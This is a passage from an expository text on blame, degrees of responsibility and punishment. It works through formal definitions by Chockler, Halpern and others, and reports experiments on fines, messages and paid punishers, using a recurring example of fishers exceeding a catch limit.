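| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief and desire together explained most of the variation in every kind of judgement, including punishment. But the outcome mattered about seven times as much for punishment as for wrongness, and blame followed a similar pattern to punishment. The exact shares depend on the stories, and a death would presumably have mattered more than a burned hand. If two fishers both set out to take sixteen and one ends up with ten because a net tears, the others will probably think both acted equally wrongly, but be harsher on the one who brought home sixteen.

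In a further experiment, the partner lets go of Jenny's metal in time but then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned. Surprisingly, people blamed Jenny less for trying to burn her partner in this case than when nobody got burned. Cushman's explanation is that people make two assessments. In the first they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the second they start from an act and examine the mind behind it. When there is no harm, they make only the second assessment, which counts against Jenny. When there is a harm that she did not cause, they also make the first, which counts in her favor and lowers her total blame. Malle and colleagues think that people instead average the blame for Jenny's attempt with her lack of blame for the partner's own accident. Cushman's result fits both explanations.

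Outcomes can also be evidence about what somebody was thinking. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, review research on this "backwards inference" from an outcome to the thoughts of the person who caused it. For example, the fishers might easily believe that someone who landed eleven fish had miscounted, but not someone who landed forty. Some of the influence of outcomes on blame may therefore be reasonable. Cushman's stories limited this inference by stating what Jenny believed and wanted, but outcomes still affected blame.

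### Degrees of responsibility

If the fish stock collapses because several people overfished, it might have collapsed even if one of them had not, so asking whether that person caused the collapse is too crude. Computer scientists have tried to define how responsible each agent is in such cases, partly so that software can calculate it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. They then relax this test. An act can also count as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some changes to the other facts. If k is the smallest number of changes needed, the degree of responsibility is

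1 / (k + 1).

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5. If any one of the six had voted the other way, the candidate would have lost. No other votes need to change first, so k = 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before one more switch could change the result. Then k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Those who voted for the loser have degree 0 for the victory.

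These degrees measure how close each agent came to being decisive, so they need not add up to 1. In the 6 to 5 vote they add up to 6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. Suppose the lake's stock collapses if three or more of the five fishers take sixteen. If exactly three do, each of them has degree 1. If all five do, two would have to stop before any single fisher's choice mattered, so each has degree 1/3.

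Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened, whether or not the agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After they all fire, the one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

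The calculation for a fisher who takes sixteen works the same way. Say that the fisher puts the chance that exactly two others will overfish at 30%, and the chance that exactly three will at 20%. In the remaining cases fewer than two do, and the stock survives. With two others, the fisher's own choice decides the matter and has degree 1. With three, one of them would have to stop first, so the degree is 1/2. The fisher's degree of blame for a collapse is therefore

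0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4.

A fisher who miscounted and believed there were ten fish in the boat saw no chance of contributing to a collapse, and so has degree 0. Chockler and Halpern point out that one can instead use the beliefs an agent ought to have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. The fisher who miscounted has degree 0.4 if judged by what a careful count would have shown, the same as the one who took sixteen on purpose. The mathematics is the same for either set of beliefs, so the fishers still have to argue about which to use.

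### The cost of doing otherwise

The definition cannot distinguish greed from feeding a starving neighbour, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of the alternatives. We would not usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. For each thing the agent could have done instead, they calculate

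δ × (N − extra cost) / N.

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been under the alternative, and the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than what the agent did. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives costs less weight. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

In the lake example, the fisher's choice matters only if exactly two others overfish, so stopping at ten fish lowers the probability of a collapse by 0.3. Suppose N is 10, giving up the money from six fish has a cost of 1, and letting a neighbour starve has a cost of 9.

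| What happened | δ | Extra cost of the best alternative | Blameworthiness for a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took sixteen for the money | 0.3 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Fed a neighbour who had no other food | 0.3 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Fed a neighbour, but the others would have shared if asked | 0.3 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Miscounted, judged by the fisher's own beliefs | 0 | – | 0 |
| Miscounted, judged by what a careful count would have shown | 0.3 | 1 | 0.27 |

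The numbers are invented, but comparing them shows that a good cause excuses very little if there was an easy way to serve it without breaking the norm. Because blameworthiness in this sense leaves out intention, the greedy fisher and the careless one score the same, which seems wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The greedy fisher would have stopped at ten if the other six fish had been worthless, but would still have taken them if the stock had been safe either way. So the fisher intended to get the fish but not to cause the collapse. Their account leaves open how to combine intention and blameworthiness into one judgement, and how to choose N.

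### Dividing blame within a group

Blame is also hard to assign in larger groups. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is nearly sure that ten others will, so they all overfish. Since no fisherman thought his own choice would matter, each has blameworthiness close to 0, even though together they wiped out the fish.

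Their solution is to assess the group first. A group is blameworthy to the extent that its members could have made the outcome less likely by coordinating, with a reduction for how difficult coordinating would have been. Fishermen are very much to blame as a group if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, but hardly to blame if they have no common language.

They divide the group's blame with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation. A member's share is the average amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the group's total, do not depend on how the members are named, and never shrink for an agent whose contribution to every group stays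 the same or increases.

For example, suppose that three fishers, A, B and C, all overfish, and that the stock would have survived if at least two had stopped, but not if only one had. A speaks to both of the others, but B and C do not speak to each other and cannot coordinate without A. Any group that contains A and at least one other fisher therefore has blameworthiness 1, and every other group has 0.

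| Order of joining | Who raises the group's blameworthiness from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is decisive in four of the six orders and so gets 2/3 of the blame, while B and C get 1/6 each. All three caught the same number of fish, but A had the best chance to organise a solution.

Under this rule, even members who behaved well can bear some blame. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone considers worth passing. One member who voted no has blameworthiness of about 0.073, while another with the same beliefs and costs who voted yes still has about 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. A fisher who always stops at ten but never objects to anyone else's catch could be partly to blame for the same reason.

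Applying the rule requires estimating what every possible subgroup could have achieved and at what cost. Five fishers form 32 subgroups, counting the empty one, and 100 fishers form more than 10³⁰. Most of the estimates concern events that never happened, such as a conversation between A and B. Friedenberg and Halpern attribute a more basic objection to the philosopher David Cooper, who argued that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members, just as one cannot say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. If he is right, the shares need not add up to the group's total.

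*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses a similar rule to trace violations in simulated networks of up to several hundred agents. The rule tests whether an event would still have occurred if only certain agents had been able to influence what led up to it. There are too many subgroups to check, so the system samples a few. It infers who influenced whom from statistical tests of whether one agent's past behaviour helps predict later events. In simulations where a tenth of the agents could misbehave arbitrarily, the agent it ranked most responsible was the right one 97% of the time on average. This is a good result for finding the source of a problem, but prediction is an imperfect guide to causation, and the rule ignores what the agents believed and what they would have had to give up to act differently.

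### Blame as an act

If the other four fishers keep their judgement to themselves, the fifth has no reason to change. Saying it aloud may help, but it can also start a quarrel. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities limit such harm by expecting people to back up blame with evidence. This gives the blamer a reason to check the facts before speaking and gives the accused evidence to respond to.

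The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) that the basic form of blame is communicative. One person tells another that they have done wrong, so that the two come closer to a shared understanding of what happened. If that is right, a rebuke starts an exchange, and the reply matters as much as the rebuke.

The fifth fisher's possible answers match the questions in the path model. The fisher can deny the event ("It was ten"), the cause ("That wasn't my boat") or the intention ("I didn't mean to"). Malle and colleagues use the model to separate excuses from justifications. An excuse explains why the agent could not have prevented an unintended violation, or had no obligation to, while a justification gives an acceptable reason for an intended one. "I didn't mean to" is therefore only part of an excuse, because the others can answer that the fisher should have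 counted. "My neighbour was starving" is a justification, which fails if the others don't believe it or think there was a better way to help.

People use these answers very often. Malle and colleagues cite a study by Dersley and Wootton in which the accused at least partly contested 95% of complaints made to their face. In another, by Alberts, denials and justifications made up 65% of spouses' responses to their partner's complaints. Some of these answers are probably self-serving, but an accurate excuse corrects a mistaken judgement, and a penalty imposed before anyone hears it may fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy.

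If the fifth fisher has no good answer, they can still repair the violation by admitting it, apologising and making up for it, for example by taking only four fish the next day. That brings the catch over the two days back within the limit, and the others have heard the fisher accept the norm, so they may see no need for a penalty. Malle and colleagues describe similar practices among hunter-gatherers, who often settled disputes through criticism, negotiation and mild compensation, and in modern restorative justice, where offenders meet their victims. Malle and colleagues concede that their account of blame as a social act goes far beyond the current evidence.

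Repair depends heavily on how people express blame and on their relationship. Couples in Alberts's interviews disliked yelling and personal attacks most, and preferred calm, constructive criticism. An angry accusation often brings a counter-accusation, and the discussion moves away from the fish. Strangers have less reason to make the effort, because they have no relationship to preserve. The fishers will meet again tomorrow, so they have a reason to listen and the fifth fisher has a reason to be honest.

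An apology alone is easy to make, and a fisher could offer one every week while still taking sixteen fish. Giving up six fish is more convincing because the fisher loses something. The excuse of a miscount also gets weaker each time it is used, since a fisher whose neighbours have already complained about one knows to count twice.

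## Revenge, deterrent punishment and normative sanction

Suppose the fifth fisher claims yet again to have miscounted, and the next morning a neighbour cuts the fisher's net in front of the whole village. The villagers can't tell from the cut net whether the neighbour wants to get even, to make the fisher afraid of taking sixteen again, or to make the fisher accept the limit of ten.

In *A cognitive model of punishment*, Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte (2010) distinguish three reactions to a wrong, which are revenge, punishment and sanction. They criticise earlier research for treating punishment as a single behaviour, which makes it hard to explain why penalties affect people so differently. "Deterrent punishment" and "normative sanction" are clearer names for the last two, since "sanction" can also mean any reaction to the breaking or keeping of a norm.

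### Three reasons to cut a net

The model begins with the problem of influencing an agent that makes its own decisions. The neighbour cannot directly give the fisher a goal, but can change what the fisher believes, and a new belief may combine with an existing goal to produce another goal. Giardini and colleagues call this cognitive influencing. For example, a fisher who wants an intact net and comes to believe that the neighbour will cut it after every large catch has a reason to stop at ten.

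| | Revenge | Deterrent punishment | Normative sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that trigger it | The offence was intentional; the target was mainly or solely responsible; the avenger has lost property or honour and must restore it in front of the target and onlookers | Somebody is responsible; there is damage to make good; the offence will happen again (not every punisher holds all three) | Somebody has violated a norm |
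| Goals | To make the target suffer and restore the avenger's standing | To prevent a repeat; sometimes also to repay the harm in proportion or to keep a place in a hierarchy | To teach the norm and have people keep it |
| Change sought in the target | A belief that the avenger strikes back when wronged | A belief that a repeat will bring harm, and so a goal of not repeating the act | A belief that the norm exists and that the target broke it, and so a goal of complying with it |
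| Change sought in onlookers | A belief that the avenger has restored the lost honour | Sometimes the same belief and goal as in the target | The same beliefs about the norm and its violation, and a sense that people are watching |

A neighbour who takes revenge is responding to what the fisher has already done. The audience matters because honour depends on what other people think. The fisher may well stop at ten afterwards, but that would be unintended, since the neighbour may never have thought about the fisher's next catch.

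Deterrent punishment aims to make the fisher's next catch smaller. The fisher does not have to agree with the limit, or even know there is one, as long as they connect large catches with cut nets. But their new goal of keeping catches small depends on the threat, so it may disappear on a foggy day when nobody can see the boats.

A neighbour who imposes a normative sanction wants the fisher to think about the limit itself. A hole in a net does not easily convey that a limit exists and that the fisher broke it, so the neighbour will probably have to say something like "We agreed on ten." Ideally, the fisher then stops at ten because of the agreement, even when fog hides the catch from the neighbour.

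Giardini and colleagues summarise the differences in formulas. Here x is the agent that reacts, y is the target, G is a goal, B is a belief, and N marks a belief or goal as normative:

- revenge: Gx → (By)
- deterrent punishment: Gx ((By) → (Gy))
- normative sanction: Gx ((NBy) → (NGy))

An agent x who takes revenge on y wants y to believe something. In deterrent punishment, x also wants that belief to give y a goal. In a normative sanction, the belief must be about a norm, and the goal must be to comply with it.

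Someone who sees only the knife cannot tell which formula applies, but the model implies that the neighbour would choose differently if circumstances changed.

| Would the neighbour still cut the net if... | Revenge | Deterrent punishment | Normative sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fisher were leaving the lake for good? | Yes | Only to warn others | Only to teach others |
| the fisher would never learn who did it? | Probably not | Yes, if the fisher would still fear a repeat | Yes, if the fisher would still learn the reason |
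| the fisher had sincerely accepted the limit? | Yes | Only if the neighbour still expected a repeat | Only to teach others |
| the fisher had harmed the neighbour in a way that no norm forbids? | Yes | Yes, to prevent more harm | No |

*An evolutionary account of reactions to a wrong* (Andrighetto, Giardini and Conte, 2013) revised the model. It dropped proportionate repayment from the aims of punishment, leaving only deterrence, and compared the risks of the three reactions. Nobody can measure suffering objectively, so an avenger may easily go too far and start a feud. Without an agreed scale of penalties, a target may see a deterrent punishment as unfair, which can make it less effective. The main risk of a normative sanction is misunderstanding. If the fisher takes the cut net for an act of spite, he or she will not form a belief about the limit. By that reasoning, a neighbour who wants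 to teach the norm should probably not cut the net.

### How a penalty could lead to internalisation

Parents often punish a child while asking the child to behave well for the sake of behaving well. Giardini and colleagues admit that this looks paradoxical, because the penalty gives the child a selfish reason to obey. They think internalisation explains it. This is the process by which an agent turns enforcement by others into self-enforcement, through self-esteem and feelings such as guilt.

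On the lake, the process would start when the fisher connects the cut net with the limit and comes to believe that the limit is a norm. This belief suggests a goal, stopping at ten fish, which the fisher can adopt or reject. A fisher who adopts it to avoid losing another net will reconsider whenever the risk changes. One who adopts it because people ought to keep agreements will feel guilty about taking an eleventh fish even if nobody saw. After some years, the fisher may stop at ten from habit, without thinking about the agreement.

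Giardini and colleagues expect agents who have received normative sanctions to comply more consistently than agents who have only been punished, and to defend the norm better. The group would then need fewer penalties and fewer resources for enforcement. They present these as hypotheses and leave open the conditions under which people internalise a norm. It is difficult to get a fisher who stops at ten to avoid losing a net to stop at ten for the norm's sake. A penalty could even hinder this change if the fisher concludes that the limit matters only when a neighbour is looking.

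### Fines with and without a message

Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested part of this claim with 144 students at the University of Valencia. The students played thirty rounds of the public goods game in fixed groups of four, again with 20 tokens each per round, and saw what the others in their group contributed. The first ten and last ten rounds were ordinary. In rounds 11 to 20, group members could fine one another in twelve groups, send one another messages in another twelve, and do both in the remaining twelve.

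A player could assign up to ten penalty points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Messages were free and took the form "One should contribute X", with the sender filling in the number and choosing one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was what one should do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. Penalty points alone roughly correspond to deterrent punishment, and penalty points with messages to normative sanction, though the players may have had other motives.

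| Available in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Fines and messages | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups whose members could both fine one another and send messages contributed the most and used very few fines. Players who could only fine one another did so almost six times as often. Even after the cost of fines was subtracted, players with both tools earned 31% more over rounds 11 to 20 than players with fines only. At least in this game, adding messages made enforcement cheaper.

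The effect on contributions is less certain than it looks in the table. Groups that could only use fines started about two tokens lower, although this difference was not statistically significant. Measured from each treatment's own starting level, contributions in rounds 16 to 20 rose by 6.2 tokens with both tools and by 4.4 with fines only, a gap of 1.8 tokens compared with 3.8 in the raw figures. With only twelve groups per treatment, either gap could be partly due to chance.

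The last ten rounds are the best test of robustness, because nobody could fine anyone or send a message. If the players had fully internalised a norm of contributing about 14 tokens, they would have kept doing so. Instead, contributions fell everywhere. The groups that had used both tools fell to 9.08, but they were the only ones to stay above their starting level. This is some evidence that the combination has a more lasting effect than either tool alone, but internalisation may not be the reason. Players who had just seen the others contribute 14 tokens may have expected them to continue and been willing to match them.

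The messages pointed to a norm, but they also contained a number, which helped players agree on how much to contribute. Players with only fines had to work this out by trial and error. Among players who could also fine one another, the most popular reason was that everyone would be better off, which appeals more to shared interest than to duty. A cleaner test would compare "one should contribute 15" with a neutral suggestion of 15, each combined with the same fines.

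Andrighetto and colleagues also built a simulation in which two drives determined the agents' behaviour. One favoured whatever had earned the most, and the other grew stronger as the norm became more salient. The simulation produced a pattern similar to that of the students' game, although contributions collapsed faster at the end. Attention to norms could therefore explain the results, but the programmers had built that attention into the agents from the start.

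By contrast, when Janssen and colleagues had earlier let players talk at length and decide for themselves whether to have fines, cooperation lasted longer after talk alone than after talk with fines. Noussair and Tucker let players combine fines with points that expressed disapproval. Contributions rose more than with either tool alone, but the cost of the fines still reduced the groups' earnings. Disapproval points show a player that others are unhappy, but not how much they think the player should contribute, which might explain why a message with a number worked better.

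### Whether punishers want offenders to understand

A normative sanction only makes sense if the punisher cares what the target learns from it. In *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) measured how much people care about this by making them choose a less severe punishment if they wanted the target to receive an explanation.

The experimenters recruited 1,959 people online and matched most of them in pairs. One member of each pair divided fifty small tasks between the two, who would receive the same pay whatever the split. The experimenters secretly allowed only very unfair splits, so the other member had to do at least forty of the tasks. The wronged members then learned that each person in the pair would receive a surprise bonus of one dollar, and that they could leave their partner's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents at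 no cost to themselves.

A partner who lost 90 cents would receive ten cents and never know there had been more. Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message, and its content varied between groups. The results below come from the 805 wronged members who gave usable answers.

| What the partner would learn with the 50-cent cut | Share who chose that cut |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The size of the cut | 26% |
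| The size and the reason | 41% |
| The size, the reason and who decided on it | 34% |

When the message gave the reason for the cut as well as its size, the share of people who chose the milder cut rose from 26% to 41%. The share who took nothing hardly changed. Almost all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents, but who were willing to let an unfair partner keep 40 cents more if the partner would find out why the rest was missing.

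When Molnar and colleagues asked how bad the partner would feel, the wronged members gave almost the same answer whether or not the message included the reason, so a belief that an explanation would hurt more probably does not account for their choices. Some hoped to improve the partner's behaviour towards others, and they were more likely to choose the milder cut. But taking this hope into account reduced the effect of the explanation by only about a sixth.

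These results do not fit the three-way model well. In the model, avengers want the target to know who punished them, but here naming the punisher added nothing and may have made the milder cut less attractive, perhaps because strangers online have no honour to restore and no community watching. The desire to give a reason looks more like normative sanction, but most of it had little to do with future conduct. People also seem to want an offender to understand the wrong for its own sake. The model has no separate place for this motive, which is close to Miranda Fricker's view of blame as a search for shared understanding.

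If understanding is what matters, a message without a fine might work as well. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect penalties that communicate disapproval but cost the target nothing to be as effective as penalties that impose a cost. In some situations, people preferred the costless penalties. They also expected a target to learn more from a penalty whose message was easy to infer.

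The Valencia experiment suggests that those expectations hold only for a while. In the first five rounds after the change, groups that could only send messages contributed about as much as groups that could also impose fines. In the next five, they contributed considerably less than the groups with fines, presumably because players noticed that nothing happened to those who ignored the messages. On the lake, saying "We agreed on ten" may work the first time, but it is unlikely to work the fifth time if the fisher has kept the extra fish on each occasion.

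### Mixed motives

The neighbour with the knife could easily want to hurt the fisher, prevent another catch of sixteen and defend the limit, all at once. If most real punishers have such mixed motives, sorting their acts into three kinds may seem pointless. Andrighetto and colleagues themselves say the reactions overlap in several respects. They also disagree with McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, who think revenge evolved because it deters future harm. Both groups could be right, since a desire for revenge may have evolved because it deterred people, even if avengers never think about deterrence.

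Revenge can also be a duty. The Kanun, a body of customary law in northern Albania and Kosovo, prescribed how people should avenge a killing, depending on their kinship with the victim. A man who avoided this duty could not restore his honour, and his whole family shared the blame. An avenger under the Kanun may therefore have been obeying a norm, perhaps reluctantly, even though his act counts as purely personal in the model.

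Asking people why they punish does not settle what their motives are. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, cite experiments by Carlsmith in which people preferred deterrence when making laws but based actual sentences mainly on what the offender deserved. A neighbour who says they punished someone "for the good of the lake" may sincerely believe it but be wrong about their own motive.

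The objection is a good reason not to label whole people or whole acts, but it is weaker against the model as a list of goals that can be present in different strengths. Molnar and colleagues changed one feature of the penalty at a time and measured how many people changed their choice, so they did not have to decide whether each person was an avenger or a teacher. The same method could work on the lake. A neighbour who loses interest in cutting nets as soon as the fisher plans to move away was probably not after revenge. Such tests show what moves people on average, so they are little help to the fisher with the cut net, who has to judge one particular punisher.

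### What targets conclude when punishers are paid

The target of a punishment has to guess the punisher's motive from the circumstances. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, changed one of these circumstances by paying people to punish. They reasoned that the target learns little about norms from a penalty if the punisher may only have wanted the money.

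In the basic game, one player, called the dictator, receives $20 and either keeps it or splits it equally with a second player, who has no say. A third player, whom the choice does not affect, can then take money from the dictator. In the first experiment, 950 dictators made this choice once. About 58% shared when there was no punisher, 59% with an unpaid punisher, and 49% when they knew that the punisher would receive a bonus for punishing. The size of the penalty, $5 or $10, made no significant difference.

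In a second experiment, with several rounds, the researchers also recorded what punishers did. Paid punishers penalised 72% of the dictators who kept everything, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. But they also penalised 23% of those who shared, compared with 8%. To see how this affected a dictator's incentives, let p be the chance of a penalty for keeping the money, q the chance of a penalty for sharing, and L the size of the penalty. Keeping the money brings in 20 − pL dollars on average and sharing brings in 10 − qL, so a dictator gains

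10 − (p − q)L

dollars by keeping it. If the recorded rates applied to the $10 penalty, the gain was $5.70 with unpaid punishers and $5.10 with paid ones. Payment therefore made selfishness slightly less profitable, and yet fewer dictators shared. The drop began in the first round with paid punishers, before they had penalised anyone.

The dictators did not know these rates and may have feared that paid punishers would penalise everybody. So in a third experiment the researchers secretly replaced the punishers with a program that penalised every selfish choice by $10 and never penalised sharing. A dictator now ended up with $10 either way. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between dictators who thought the punisher was paid and those who thought the punisher was unpaid did not close.

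Sharing did increase when punishers could act only against dictators who kept everything. This happened whether or not the punisher was paid, but the increase was larger with paid punishers. The rule removed the fear of an undeserved penalty and made clear what the penalties were for. Alam and Rai acknowledge that their experiments do not separate these two explanations. A survey gives some support to the second, since 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher thought the point of the game was to maximise earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one.

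People tend not to foresee these effects. When 399 people in the second player's position could choose their conditions, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Most of those who chose a paid punisher also chose the larger penalty. Judging by the sharing rates in the first experiment, they could expect an average of $4.73 with that combination, compared with $5.84 with no punisher.

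Giardini and colleagues define a normative sanction by what the punisher intends, but its effect depends on what the target thinks the punisher intends. When the neighbour gains nothing by confronting the fisher and risks a fight, it is easier to believe that the neighbour cares about the limit. If the village paid a bounty of three fish for every net cut after a catch of sixteen, a neighbour who cared only about the limit would look just like one who wanted the bounty, and the fisher would have less reason to take the cut as a lesson about the limit. Alam and Rai expect the same problem when a target suspects racial bias or cruelty.

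People in the experiments shared about as much with an unpaid punisher as with no punisher, so the results do not show that unpaid punishment works. The experiments also cover only Americans playing with strangers. Neighbours on a lake have years of other evidence about one another's motives, so a small bounty might mislead them less.

### Choosing a sanction

The neighbour has many options besides cutting a net. Nardin and colleagues draw on law, sociology, psychology and computer science to sort these options along six dimensions.

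| Dimension | Possible values | Examples on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement | A fine; thanks; a week's ban from the lake; advice on counting; the loan of a basket that holds ten fish |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | A penalty from the village council; a neighbour's rebuke |
| Locus | Self-directed or other-directed | The fisher's own guilt; a rebuke from somebody else |
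| Mode | Direct or indirect | Taking back six fish; warning others about the fisher |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | Praise; a fine |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | A public rebuke; quietly trusting the fisher less |

Cutting the net is informal, other-directed, direct, negative and noticeable, whatever the neighbour's motive. The three-way model of revenge, deterrent punishment and normative sanction therefore concerns only purpose, and even there it does not quite match Nardin and colleagues' scheme. They define a sanction as a reaction whose main aim is to promote compliance, which excludes revenge. In their scheme, a normative sanction would combine punishment with guidance. A cut net also incapacitates the fisher until somebody mends it, which may suit a neighbour who no longer expects fear or persuasion to work.

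The table also shows that imposing a normative sanction carries some risk of retaliation. The neighbour can avoid that risk by reacting in a way the fisher won't notice, such as quietly refusing to lend tools. But a fisher who does not notice the reaction, or cannot connect it with the sixteen fish, learns nothing about the limit.

Nardin and colleagues illustrate the choice with three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, who agree to sell at least 350 kilowatt-hours of solar power each in one month. Their buyer pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if together they deliver 1,000 or more, and 2 cents if they deliver less. Mary's panel breaks down because she ignored the manufacturer's advice on servicing. If she delivered nothing and John and Joseph delivered 350 each, the two men would receive $14 between them instead of $35. They could ask her for compensation, suggest regular servicing, trust her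 less, tell others that she is unreliable, or let it go.

John lets Mary's offence go because she has always been reliable. Joseph has no experience with her, so he does what others usually do in such cases and tells people that she is unreliable. Both choices fit research by Petersen and colleagues, which Nardin and colleagues describe. The seriousness of an offence determined how severe a penalty people wanted, but whether they chose to penalise the offender at all also depended on how valuable the offender was to them as a future associate. Signs of that value included past contributions, remorse and kinship.

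Many earlier programs for software agents attached a fixed penalty to each norm, which does not allow for John's choice. Nardin and colleagues propose a process in which an agent detects a violation, decides whether and how to respond, responds, and records what happened so that it can choose better next time. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) also argues for designing enforcement from the individual agent's point of view.

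Joseph checks whether his warning has stopped other people from forming partnerships with Mary, and values the warning more highly if it has. That measures how much the warning hurt her rather than whether she follows the norm, which required her to deliver the power she had promised. He would learn more by checking whether she now has her panel serviced. Even then, he could not tell whether she did so because she feared another warning or because she accepted that she owed her partners a working panel. To find out, he would have to stop checking on her for a while, as the Valencia experiment in effect did in its last ten rounds, and risk losing another month's income.

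## Functional pressure toward conformity

Joseph warned people about Mary because he wanted them to know she was unreliable. But Mary could have felt similar pressure from someone who wanted nothing from her. If John had grumbled over dinner about the $10.50 he had lost, Mary might have booked a technician just to avoid another dinner like it. Functional pressure is an unintended effect of behaviour that pushes others to conform and helps keep that behaviour going.

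### Four combinations

Castelfranchi classifies social control by whether it is intended and whether it comes from a central authority or from the agents themselves.

| | From a central authority | From the agents themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The village council fines anyone who lands more than ten fish | A neighbour tells the fifth fisher, "We agreed on ten" |
| Unintended | The council puts lamps on the jetty so that nobody trips, and everyone can now see the catches | Villagers stroll along the shore after dinner, and fishers feel awkward landing sixteen fish in front of them |

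Nobody has to persuade the villagers to take their stroll, so this kind of control doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to enforce the limit. It is also easy to lose, because a council might switch off the lamps to save money without realizing that catches would go up.

One person can exert both intended and unintended pressure to conform at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists disapproving body language among the ways people enforce norms, and people often frown without deciding to. Castelfranchi points out that conforming to a norm also communicates something to others, whether or not anyone intends it. A fisher who stops at the agreed limit of ten fish may only want to keep the agreement, but the catch also shows a newcomer that the limit is in force.

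### How an effect becomes a function

Most actions have many unintended effects, and few of these are functions. Castelfranchi (1998), in *Through the Minds of the Agents*, defined a function by a loop with five steps:

1. An agent acts on its beliefs to reach some goal.
2. The action has an effect that the agent does not intend and may not know about.
3. This effect strengthens the beliefs or goals behind the action.
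4. The agent therefore becomes more likely to do the same thing in similar circumstances.
5. The action now persists partly because of the effect, which the agent still does not intend.

A victim may complain only because she is hurt. The fifth fisher, hurrying home with sixteen fish, runs over a neighbour's lines, and a hook tears the neighbour's hand. The neighbour's first yelp is a reflex, so it doesn't satisfy step 1. The minute of insults that follows is an action, because she wants to let out her anger and believes that the fisher can hear her. She isn't thinking about the limit of ten fish. The next day the fisher, who is ashamed, stops at ten and rows home slowly.

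So far the smaller catch is only a side effect of the shouting. It becomes a function of the shouting if it strengthens something she acts on. Perhaps she has always assumed that people on this lake are decent enough that she can shout at them. The fisher's better behaviour confirms this, and she shouts again the next time somebody crosses her lines. If the fisher had rammed her boat instead, she might have kept quiet in future, and the pressure would have ended.

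But if shouting works, the neighbour will probably notice, and she may then start shouting in order to change what others do. Castelfranchi takes this puzzle from the philosopher Jon Elster, who asked how a benefit could keep agents who plan repeating an action without the benefit becoming one of their intentions. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) offers part of an answer, which is that many of the beliefs behind an action are tacit. Someone walking to the office assumes without thinking that the floor will hold, and becomes surer of it with every safe step. The neighbour's assumption about decent people could get stronger in the same way.

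This shows that functions are possible among agents who think ahead, but not that they are stable. Some victims will work out what their complaints achieve, and from then on they will complain as a deliberate means of control. Deliberate behavior can also become automatic, as with Castelfranchi's example of a driver who once decided to stop at each red light and no longer has to decide.

Passers-by who deter crime are a clearer case because they have less chance to notice their effect. A woman walks to the bakery at dusk to buy bread. A thief sees her and leaves a bicycle alone, but she never learns about it. The street stays safe, so she still tacitly believes it is safe and walks there again the next evening.

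In a simple model of such a loop, thieves strike only on evenings when fewer than 20 people are out. The number of people out rises by ten after an evening without theft, up to a maximum of 100, and falls by ten after an evening with one. A street that starts with 30 people fills up, while one that starts with 15 drops to 5 and then to none. One cold evening that leaves only 15 people outside can therefore empty a street that had been getting busier, even though nobody has changed their mind about theft.

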